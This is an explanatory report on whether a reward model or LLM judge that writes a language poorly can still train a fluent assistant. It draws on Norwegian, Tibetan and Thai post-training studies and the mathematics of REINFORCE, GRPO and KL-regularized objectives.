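# Does a reward model need to write a language fluently to train another model in it?

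## Judges, reward models and fluency: the background

A large language model acquires most of its command of a language in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user types, and it needs further training, called post-training, to become an assistant that answers questions. English has ample material for post-training because people have written many example answers and strong English models can write more. Most languages have neither a large set of example answers nor a strong model to write them. A team working in such a language may still have a good base model, because newspapers, books and websites supply enough native text for pretraining. The team can also get someone else's multilingual model, which reads the language adequately but writes it badly, and could use it to score the answers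 its own model produces. The question is whether those scores are good enough to train on.

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, studied this question for Norwegian Bokmål, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The language has about five million speakers and several base models, but no human-written instruction dataset. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) faced the same shortage in Finnish. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, they used the model they wanted to train to translate instruction and preference data into Finnish. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to one prompt, with the better answer marked. According to *SAGA* (2026), a study of Nordic language models, large collections of human preferences rarely exist for such languages. General language models usually grade the answers instead, but their verdicts vary from model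 to model.

Models write worse in languages with fewer resources. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) found that when models were given a plain prompt to write Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia, about 84 per cent of the words they produced were not Hitu. The figure for languages with middling resources was 2 or 3 per cent. Multilingual models write recognisable Norwegian, by contrast, with some wrong endings and English turns of phrase. A model that can hardly write Hitu quite possibly cannot read it either, and then it has no basis for ranking answers. In this report, a disfluent judge therefore means a model that understands the target language but writes it unnaturally or with errors.

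### How a score trains a model

The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In that field, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the policy as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

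Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the policy learns to imitate example answers. At each position in an answer, training raises the probability of the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. The user's question serves only as context. The policy learns an answer's layout and phrasing as well as its facts, so if a translation program wrote the answers, the policy learns the program's phrasing.

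In training on scores, by contrast, the policy receives a prompt in each round and writes several answers to it. A reward model, which in the broad sense means any model whose scores or rankings feed the training, scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. Samuel and colleagues had the policy write eight answers to each of 128 prompts per round. Suppose seven of the eight answers to a prompt get 5 out of 10 and the eighth gets 9. The mean is 5.5, so the eighth answer becomes more probable and each of the others slightly less so. Had all eight received a 5, the scores for that prompt would not have changed the policy. The general level of the scores therefore hardly matters, and a judge can score every answer a point too low without doing harm, provided that the better answers still get the higher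 scores.

Lambert distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, which works token by token on a specific text, from training on scores, which works on whole responses and also shows the policy what to avoid. The policy writes the responses, and the reward model contributes a number or a preference to each update. How well this protects the policy's own way of writing depends on the mathematics of the update.

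This kind of training is on-policy because the policy has just written the answers itself. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning, on-policy data come from the exact current state of the model, but people who work on preference training often also use the term for answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Samuel and colleagues stay close to the strict sense, using answers from a version of the policy only three updates old. Answers from any other model, including a translation program, are off-policy. Most recipes also add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, because long training against an imperfect scorer can make the policy drift into answers that score well but are worse.

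### Scores without words, verdicts in English

Some reward models cannot write at all. The usual construction takes a pretrained language model and adds one small layer. Prompt and answer go in together, the model turns them into long lists of numbers (its internal representation of the text), and the added layer condenses the list at the last token into a single score, r. To fit such a model, researchers collect pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and adjust the model until its scores predict those choices as well as possible under the formula

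P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred; a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. *RRC* (2026) classifies reward models that output only a score as "discriminative". Such a model writes no text, so it makes little sense to ask whether it writes Norwegian fluently. One can at most ask about the language model its makers built it from.

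An LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that tells it how to grade. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which tells the model to compare two answers, disregarding their order and length, then explain its judgment briefly and finish with the letter A, B, or C for a tie. Reward models of this family are called "generative". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates those that give only a probability or score from those that write a critique.

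Lambert reports that generative LLM judges tend to score lower than scalar reward models on reward-model benchmarks. That ranking is of limited use to a team without preference data, because a scalar model needs thousands of labelled preference pairs, preferably in the target language, before it can score anything. Such a team can still use an LLM judge, which needs only a prompt.

The prompt that Samuel and colleagues used never requires the judge to compose a sentence in the target language, Norwegian. The judge receives a conversation in Norwegian, the policy's Norwegian answer, and a reference answer (a trusted answer for comparison, here written in English by a person). It then works through five steps, all in English. It summarises what the user wants, describes how the reference answer handles the request, does the same for the policy's answer, assesses the policy's answer on correctness,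 style, safety, reasoning and conciseness, and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10. A reply in English to a Norwegian question can get at most 2. If the training program finds no number at the end of the verdict, it records a 3.

Fluency is not among the five criteria, and Samuel and colleagues stress that the reward does not explicitly target it. But the prompt's style criterion covers whether the text is easy to read and whether the tone suits friendly, polite Norwegian, so a judge with some feeling for the language could give clumsy phrasing a lower style mark.

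Multilingual judges often write their verdicts in English, which can improve their performance. *mR3* (2025) compared three setups: instructions and reasoning both in English, instructions in the target language with reasoning in English, and both in the target language. The all-English setup performed best, although additional training narrowed the gap. A judge that writes Norwegian poorly may therefore never need to write it, but the judge must still understand a Norwegian answer well enough to assess it.

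### What counts as fluent

Samuel and colleagues define fluency as the quality that makes a text natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it. Fluency is independent of truth, so an answer in perfect Norwegian can still name the wrong capital. They therefore instructed their five annotators, all native speakers, not to base their choices on correctness, completeness, creativity or length.

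Some of the faults in those guidelines are plain errors that can be checked in a grammar book. "En elsket medlem" (a beloved member) has the wrong gender, as "medlem" is neuter and takes "et". "Den første konge" (the first king) should be "den første kongen", because Norwegian normally marks definiteness twice in such phrases. "Kaffe kopp" (coffee cup) should be one word, "kaffekopp".

"Jeg vil se deg neste gang" has a different sort of fault. It literally means "I will see you next time", and every word is correctly formed, but a Norwegian saying goodbye would more naturally write "sees neste gang". The guidelines also list "være for salg", a copy of the English "be for sale" where Norwegian has "til salgs". Phrasing that carries traces of another language is called translationese. Martin Gellerstam used the term in 1986 to describe novels translated from English into Swedish. Both professional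 translators and machines produce it.

Literal translation can affect more than style. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) contains a literal Swedish rendering of "get well soon" that sounds assertive, almost like a command. A reader who received that message from an assistant could object to its tone as well as its wording, so fluency and content are hard to separate in such cases.

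Language models write translationese even when they aren't asked to translate. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared model-written text in English, German, Spanish and Greek with several kinds of reference text and found some translationese in all four languages, and clearly more outside English. All four have plenty of training data. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) discuss one suspected cause, which is that models trained mostly on English text route other languages through something like English internally. They also observe that research on evaluation had concentrated on helpfulness, accuracy, safety and fairness and had largely neglected naturalness. That has begun to change. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2026) collected 6,423 pairs of answers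 in 47 language varieties, with human judgements of native-like quality.

Fluency is hard to measure. *SAGA* gives the example of an Icelandic sentence that begins "the parliament approved the bill on", which a small Nordic model often continues with a noun in the wrong grammatical case. Metrics that count matching tokens miss this mistake, but native speakers notice it at once. Their judgement of fluency therefore carries more weight than any automatic score, including scores from the model judges whose competence is in doubt.

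### Three questions in one

This report's question can be read as one about content, namely whether a judge that writes poor Norwegian can still make a policy's Norwegian answers more correct, more helpful and safer. That depends on how well the judge reads Norwegian. If it misses a negation or misunderstands an idiom, it can rank a bad answer above a good one, which trains the policy toward the bad answer. The judge's own writing matters only as a hint of how well it reads.

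Someone who has put effort into a fluent base model will also worry that a judge with bad Norwegian could make the model less fluent. The judge writes none of the text that the policy trains on, so it cannot pass on its phrasing directly. It could do so indirectly, by giving higher marks to answers that sound like its own writing. Only experiments can settle whether judges do this strongly enough to matter, and those experiments have to measure the trained policy's fluency separately from the quality of its answers.

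The most demanding reading of the question is whether a disfluent judge can improve a policy's writing. For that, the judge's scores must reflect how natural the text is, so the judge has to recognise good Norwegian even though it does not write it.

The answers to these questions may well differ. Suppose two replies are identical except that one closes with "jeg vil se deg neste gang", which copies English phrasing, and the other with "sees neste gang". A judge that cannot distinguish them gives both the same score. It can still reward better advice, and it does not spread the English phrasing, but it will never train a policy to drop it. A judge that scores the literal version higher may be just as good at assessing advice, but every round of training with it makes the policy's Norwegian a little more English.

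## Understanding a language compared with writing it

The method of Samuel and colleagues assumes that a judge must understand the target language but need not write it fluently. This seems plausible because many people read a foreign language far better than they write it. However, a language model reads and writes with the same network, so if it writes a language badly, it could also be misunderstanding what it reads.

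### A foreign teacher marks the essays

A history teacher from Lisbon who has worked in Oslo for some years might read Norwegian newspapers without a dictionary but still make many gender errors and use Portuguese word order when she writes Norwegian. If her pupils wrote essays on the end of Norway's union with Sweden in 1905, she could see at once that one saying the Norwegian parliament declared the union dissolved was right, and that one saying Swedish troops drove Norway out was wrong. She would rank the essays for content much as a Norwegian colleague would.

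Then the school asks her to rank the same essays for style. She catches the faults she remembers a rule for, such as an adjective with the wrong ending. But if one pupil uses a Norwegian idiom and another a word-for-word translation of a foreign one, she understands both, and she may even prefer the translation because she would have put it that way herself. She can understand a text, but she cannot write naturally or reliably tell natural from unnatural phrasing. Judging phrasing is also a separate ability from writing well, since someone who has listened to Norwegian for thirty years may notice that a sentence is clumsy and still be unable to write a better one.

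To mark these essays for content, the teacher has to be able to read them and know what happened in 1905. A native speaker who had never heard of the union would mark them worse than she does.

### How well models read and notice errors

Language models do not read all languages equally well. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models' comprehension in twelve languages. The models were very accurate but fell short of human readers in every language. They did better in several Romance languages than in English, including some with fewer resources. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found an average gap of 0.077 between English and 16 other languages, on a test where the best model scored 0.489 in English. The gap was generally wider for languages with fewer digital resources. A team working in a small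 language therefore has to check that its judge can read it.

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) measured how well models distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a narrower skill than recognizing natural phrasing. They used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in a single inflection, which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". In one test, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two sentences. This is close to testing how the model would write, because a model writes by choosing probable tokens. In the other test, they asked the model directly which sentence was correct.

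Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test. The largest base models of six families averaged about 82 per cent by probability and 70 per cent when asked. After post-training, the averages were 78 and 70 per cent. Individual models varied widely. The base version of Llama 3 scored 81 per cent by probability and 55 per cent when asked, while the post-trained Gemma 4 scored 76 per cent by probability and 82 per cent when asked.

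Teams use an LLM judge by asking it, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Some models evidently give correct forms a higher probability more reliably than they identify them when asked. A model that writes a language well may therefore still judge it poorly, and one that writes it badly may judge it even worse. Even when measured by probability, the largest models picked the right sentence only 61 to 69 per cent of the time in the languages with the least web text. These results are only loosely relevant to Norwegian fluency, because all the pairs test agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, and Norwegian verbs keep the same form whatever the subject. None of the pairs tests whether a phrase is idiomatic.

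### Judging answers and producing them

Judging should generally be easier than generating, because a generator must find a good answer among an enormous number of possible texts, while a judge only has to assess the text it receives. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap in difficulty between the two tasks comes from the computation the search requires. For essays or chat answers, the check is only approximate, so picking the answers with the highest scores raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is good.

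This argument is strongest for problems with a single right answer. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), generation gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because one of them is enough, whereas a judge may have to tell borderline good answers from borderline bad ones. A policy asked for a letter of complaint, for example, can write any of thousands of acceptable ones. The same paper shows that choosing the right option from a set is easier than deciding whether a single answer is correct. Training on scores could in principle use such choices, since only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter. But Samuel and colleagues have their judge grade each answer separately, which is the harder task.

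In early experiments, models seemed to write better than they understood. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, each with a writing task and a multiple-choice task. On 10 of them, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at multiple choice. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong ones were far off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when the wrong ones had subtle faults, while people stayed accurate.

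Both models are long out of date. The paradox is also a claim that a model understands less than a person who writes equally well, which does not imply that models judge worse than they write. The drop to 19 per cent is more worrying for training on scores, because all eight answers to a prompt come from the same policy and probably differ in small ways.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared how well the same model could verify a fact and generate it. They trained models from four families on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, for example that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. At every stage they tested whether a model could name the cure, and whether it could confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. All the models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it, and at some stages verification was well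 above chance while generation was near zero. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed and verification declined much more slowly.

After Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training text with a new one, the models produced only the new answer, but when verifying answers they still accepted the old one as well. A judge with this flaw would accept both answers, so its scores could not train a policy to prefer the current one. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish factual gaps like this from aesthetic ones, where quality is hard to measure objectively. Whether a sentence sounds Norwegian is mostly an aesthetic question, so their findings support the premise for content but don't settle it for style.

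A mathematical result makes the separation between judging and generating sharper. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied reward models that derive their score from a language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = c · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model after training, π_ref the model before it, and c a fixed positive number. The score measures how much more probable training has made the answer. Razin and colleagues proved that such a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, even though raising an answer's score means raising its probability. The model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one even if training multiplies the total probability of correct answers by no more than e^(δ/c). With δ equal to c, that factor is about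 2.7. A model that produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts before training could then rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still produce a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion attempts.

They confirmed this with a small model and a graph puzzle, which is to find a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the trained model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 per cent of the time but produced no valid routes itself. This shows clearly that judging does not require generating. However, the model learned from labelled pairs of right and wrong routes, and a team without preference data has no comparable labels.

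In everyday tasks the two abilities tend to go together. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that solved more problems also judged solutions better, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had large models choose between an answer revised with user feedback and one without it. The models preferred the revised answer 87.7 per cent of the time when they could have made the improvement without the feedback, and 72.2 per cent of the time when they could not. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found a similar pattern in eleven models but describes the evidence as too limited for a firm conclusion about how the two abilities are related.

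Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that models that were better at solving problems were better judges on average, but still misjudged between 15 and 35 per cent of the problems they could solve. When the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt, every model judged correctly about 95 per cent of the time. The models had misjudged mainly because they did not know the answer.

All of this work on solving and judging measures how well a model generates by whether it gets a sum, a fact or a program right. A judge that writes clumsy Norwegian may still know the capital of Australia. If it doesn't, it can compare the Norwegian text with the English reference answer that Samuel and colleagues supply. Sun and colleagues' 95 per cent figure suggests that a reference answer helps a great deal on questions with a definite answer. It probably helps less with poems, because an English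 example cannot settle which of two Norwegian poems is better.

Bad writing is still a warning sign, because how well a model reads and writes a language depends on how much text in that language it was trained on. But a team can test directly how well a reward model understands the language, and it should give that test more weight than the grammar of what the model writes.

### Rewards that cannot write

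*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that judging needs much less capacity than writing, because the signs of an error are present in a model's intermediate states before it produces any text. If that is right, a reward model could work without writing any text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in Tibetan with such a reward.

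Their reward model is an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding and has no means of producing text. They took CINO, an encoder with extra training in Tibetan, and trained it further on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs so that translations of each other received similar embeddings. From then on it stayed fixed. The policy, a model with four billion parameters, first imitated 5,000 examples so that it would reliably write in Tibetan script. It then wrote eight candidates for each new prompt, and the encoder compared each candidate with a Tibetan reference text. With s for the similarity of the two embeddings, the reward was

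R = 1.5 · R_sim + 1.0 · R_lang, where R_sim = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s is above τ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold τ is the similarity the policy had already reached by imitation, so only improvements beyond that level earned anything. R_lang is 1 if a simple character check finds a single language and 0 if it finds a mixture. If τ were 0.5, a purely Tibetan answer with a similarity of 0.8 would earn 1.5 × 0.6 + 1, or 1.9, whether or not the Tibetan was natural, because the formula doesn't measure that.

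Zhang and colleagues tested this on Chinese-Tibetan translation and Tibetan headline writing. They compared the result with the policy after its first 5,000 examples and with a policy that had imitated all the examples. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and word sequences an answer shares with the reference.

| Measure | First 5,000 examples only | Embedding reward | Imitation of all examples |
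|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU-4 | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation, share of wins with GPT-5.2 as judge | – | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines, share of wins with GPT-5.2 as judge | – | 51.2% | 35.1% |

The policy clearly learned something from the encoder. The gains in similarity are weak evidence of this because the training rewarded similarity, but BLEU and ROUGE rose too. Imitation did better still on translation, but the policy trained that way averaged 41.8 on a Chinese reading test, against 47.0 for the policy trained with the embedding reward. On headlines, where many different answers can be good, GPT-5.2 preferred the policy trained with the embedding reward.

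No Tibetan speaker took part in the evaluation, so nobody knows whether the policy's Tibetan was fluent. The policy also started by imitating Tibetan examples, and every reward depended on a Tibetan reference. A Norwegian team would lack this kind of help. The experiment shows that a scorer that cannot write can improve the content of a policy's writing.

In a follow-up study, *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with weak Thai to write Thai titles for Chinese news. It first learned to imitate 10,000 titles that the researchers had translated from Chinese into Thai, then trained on 100,000 Chinese texts without Thai references. The reward came mainly from a reranker, a model that estimates how relevant one text is to another. Longer titles covered more of the Chinese text and scored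 better, so the policy learned to write them. Its titles grew to an average of 532 characters, against 162 for the references, despite a length penalty in the reward. Without that penalty and another for repetition, they reached 867. Su and colleagues report that the Thai also became less fluent.

They repaired the damage with another round of imitation on the same 10,000 titles. A language model judge then preferred the repaired policy to the original imitator in 72 per cent of comparisons, so the policy had learned something useful about content even as its writing got worse. A reward that doesn't measure style can still make style worse, because bad style may raise the policy's score. Samuel and colleagues' judge does at least grade conciseness, and their policy began with a much better command of its language than the Thai one.

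Su and colleagues also replaced the Tibetan reference texts with Chinese ones, and BLEU hardly changed, at 0.4523 against 0.4519. This supports the use of an English reference for Norwegian answers, though their encoder had been trained on the same collection of captions that the test came from. When they tried a general-purpose embedding model for Thai, its scores bunched between 55 and 70 and only weakly separated good titles from bad ones. An encoder needs to know both languages well enough to tell similar answers apart, but it doesn't need to be fluent in them.

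### Learning from a weaker model

Disfluent judges resemble the weak supervisors in an earlier line of research. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They trained a small model on a task with correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could do at best. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student had recovered:

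PGR = (student − weak model) / (best possible − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60 and a strong model could reach 90, a strong model that scores 75 after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80 per cent.

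Burns and colleagues reason that the weak model only needs to elicit what the strong one already knows, not teach it anything new. That describes the Norwegian policy quite well. It learned Norwegian in pretraining, and the judge's scores have to bring out helpful answers in that language.

The analogy fails because the two supervisors are weak at different things. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the weak model is bad at the task it labels, so its mistakes go straight into the student's training data, and the student does well only if it doesn't copy them. A disfluent judge is bad at writing Norwegian, but its task is not to write Norwegian or to grade fluency as such. The judge may even be a much larger model that has more knowledge than the policy about every subject except Norwegian phrasing.

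The analogy holds better for content, but there it is less reassuring. Students recovered particularly little of the gap when the task was to predict which chat answers people prefer, which is close to what an LLM judge does. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to generalise well, and the student should not train so long that it fits the weak model's errors. A judge that misreads Norwegian answers would limit a policy in the same way, however good the policy's Norwegian was.

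A judge's lack of fluency could also affect its grading. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than random noise. If a judge made slight random errors in scoring Norwegian answers, much of the error would cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent preference for answers that sound like English would not. The policy would then be learning from a supervisor that is weak at what it grades, like the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

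## Why a model trained on its own answers can stay fluent

A judge that prefers English-sounding answers can steer a policy toward them, but in Samuel and colleagues' method the policy receives only the judge's score. How much this protects the policy's fluency depends on how the training program uses that score.

### One training step

The judge scores eight answers to each of 128 prompts, or 1,024 answers per step. Each score is a whole number from 1 to 10, which carries at most 3.3 bits of information. Together, the scores carry at most about 425 bytes per step, roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

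The program has to change the policy's parameters so that its average score rises. Samuel and colleagues use a simple variant of REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that rests on the identity

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, r the score, and E the average over many prompts and answers. ∇log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. To raise the average score, the program can move the parameters in this direction for each sampled answer, in proportion to its score. The score only multiplies the change, and the policy supplies all the words in y.

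With raw scores, even a bad answer would get a push upward, because every score is positive. Samuel and colleagues therefore turn each score into an advantage, using the mean and the standard deviation s of the scores for the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / s

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6, and the deviations are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Their squares average 2, so s is √2, or about 1.41. Dividing each deviation by s gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The program makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives ±1.22 with the same signs.) Four equal scores would give four advantages of zero, whether the judge found the answers equally good or could not tell them apart.

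Dividing by s also removes the scale of the scores. A judge that uses a narrow range, giving 6, 5, 5 and 4, produces exactly the same advantages as the one above. But dividing by s can also magnify small differences. If seven of eight answers score 7 and the eighth scores 8, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. The judge's scores are partly random, so that extra point may be luck.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the best of the four answers above contains the English-sounding "være for salg", the update makes that phrase more probable along with the good advice around it, and it makes the natural "til salgs" less probable if that appears in the worst answer. A single step can therefore make the policy's Norwegian slightly worse. But if good and bad answers contain literal phrases equally often, the harmful and helpful changes roughly cancel over thousands of answers.

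Low scores do not introduce foreign words either. Suppose the policy gives "til" a probability of 80 per cent after "huset er" (the house is), "solgt" (sold) 15 per cent and "for" 5 per cent, and a bad answer continued with "til". The update lowers the probability of "til", so the combined probability of the other words rises. In the simplest case, where training directly adjusts the raw score behind each word, the raw scores of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The raw score of "solgt" then rises three times as much as that of "for", and the raw score of a word the policy would use once in a billion times hardly rises at all.

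Samuel and colleagues, for example, briefly trained their policy on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer questions before they trained it on scores, so it often replied in English to short Norwegian prompts. Asked to describe Eurovision ("Beskriv Eurovision"), it wrote three paragraphs of English. After 25 steps of training on scores, it answered the same prompt in Norwegian, though not very helpfully, and after 50 steps it always answered in Norwegian. The judge's cap on scores for English replies gave Norwegian replies a clear advantage whenever the policy produced both. The training program never showed the policy a Norwegian answer from anyone else.

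### What the ideal policy would look like

The KL penalty makes it possible to work out where training would end if it ran perfectly. With the penalty, the program tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. The sum is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were improbable under π_ref. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the starting model as where fluency is encoded, so the penalty keeps the policy in a region of reasonable language.

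To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting π* into the objective and collecting terms gives

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. The ideal policy is therefore π*, or, leaving out the constant,

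π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as new evidence.

Now take two answers, y₁ and y₂, that have the same content in different words. Their odds under the ideal policy are

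π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) · exp( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β )

If the judge's score depends only on content, the two phrasings get equal scores, so the last factor is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. This holds even if the judge can't identify the better Norwegian phrasing.

Suppose a policy starts out wrong 70 per cent of the time and phrases one answer in ten in a literal, English-sounding way. The judge gives right answers 8 and wrong ones 6, whatever the phrasing, and β is 1.

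| Answer | Probability at the start | Score | Probability under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, natural phrasing | 27% | 8 | 68.4% |
| Right, literal phrasing | 3% | 8 | 7.6% |
| Wrong, natural phrasing | 63% | 6 | 21.6% |
| Wrong, literal phrasing | 7% | 6 | 2.4% |

The share of right answers rises from 30 to 76 per cent, while the literal phrasing still appears in one answer out of ten. A judge that can't assess Norwegian style has made the policy much more accurate without changing its style.

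The smaller β is, the more it matters that the judge scores the phrasings equally. One extra point for the literal phrasing would multiply its odds by 2.7 with β at 1, and by 22,000 with β at 0.1. Samuel and colleagues set β to 0.01, but they apply it to rescaled scores, so that value doesn't fit directly into the formula. Even so, a weak penalty gives little protection against a judge that scores one phrasing higher.

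Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, state the same result for equally correct answers and tested it on a toy problem. A small policy chose among 100 actions, half of which, in two separate blocks, earned a reward. They trained the policy with GRPO, a common algorithm that, like Samuel and colleagues' program, compares each answer with the others in its group. With any KL penalty above zero, the policy kept using both blocks.

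### Where real training departs from the ideal

No one trains a language model all the way to π*. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train to convergence and often leave out the explicit penalty. Even without the penalty, a policy that starts from the base model and stops early tends to stay near that model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that GRPO and similar algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective above. How the odds between phrasings change during training therefore matters, and this depends on how the network stores its choices.

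In the most favourable case, one part of the network determines the content of an answer and a separate part determines its wording. The probability of an answer is then π(content|x) · π(wording|content, x). If the score depends only on content, the updates to the wording part average to zero for any given content, so on average no training step changes the wording.

The opposite extreme is a network with one adjustable number for each complete answer. Suppose that a good answer has a common phrasing with a probability of 30 per cent and a rarer one with 10 per cent, and that everything else the policy writes is worse. Both phrasings deserve the same score, but the policy produces the common one three times as often, so training raises its number three times as much. One moderate step could move the odds between them from 3 to 1 to nearly 4 to 1, and further steps widen the gap. *Expected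 Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this tendency to settle on a few of several equally good outcomes and traces it to the goal of maximising the average score. According to the paper, a KL penalty only pushes against the tendency and needs careful tuning.

Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, which keeps the base model's ranking among valid answers. If so, training with a small β tends toward policies that repeat a few safe answers. In a second experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to find paths through a graph. After GRPO, its routes varied relatively little, even though several were equally correct.

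A loss of variety doesn't necessarily make a model less fluent. If the policy usually phrases something as a native speaker would, training makes its Norwegian more uniform and, if anything, more natural. But if its most common phrasing is a literal translation, training could make that phrasing even more common, even if the judge's scores don't depend on style.

The problem is more serious when wording and content are connected. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), researchers used GRPO to train small models on school mathematics problems translated into five languages. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. At the start of training, one model with three billion parameters wrote 83 per cent of its words in Ukrainian when reasoning about Ukrainian problems. By the end, only 0.3 per cent were in Ukrainian and nearly all the rest were in English.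 Its accuracy had risen by 17 percentage points, to 71 per cent.

The reward never compared the languages, and the model trained only on its own text. But the model solved problems more reliably when it happened to reason in English, so English reasoning earned more positive advantages. Because the same parameters serve all prompts, training that made English more likely on a hard problem also made it more likely on an easy one. A smaller model from another family kept 99 per cent of its words in Ukrainian after the same training. It also kept to Korean on the easier problems, but when the researchers mixed in harder ones, the share of Korean words fell from 94 to about 15 per cent. Adding a reward for staying in the prompt's language almost completely prevented the switch from Ukrainian, but lowered accuracy slightly.

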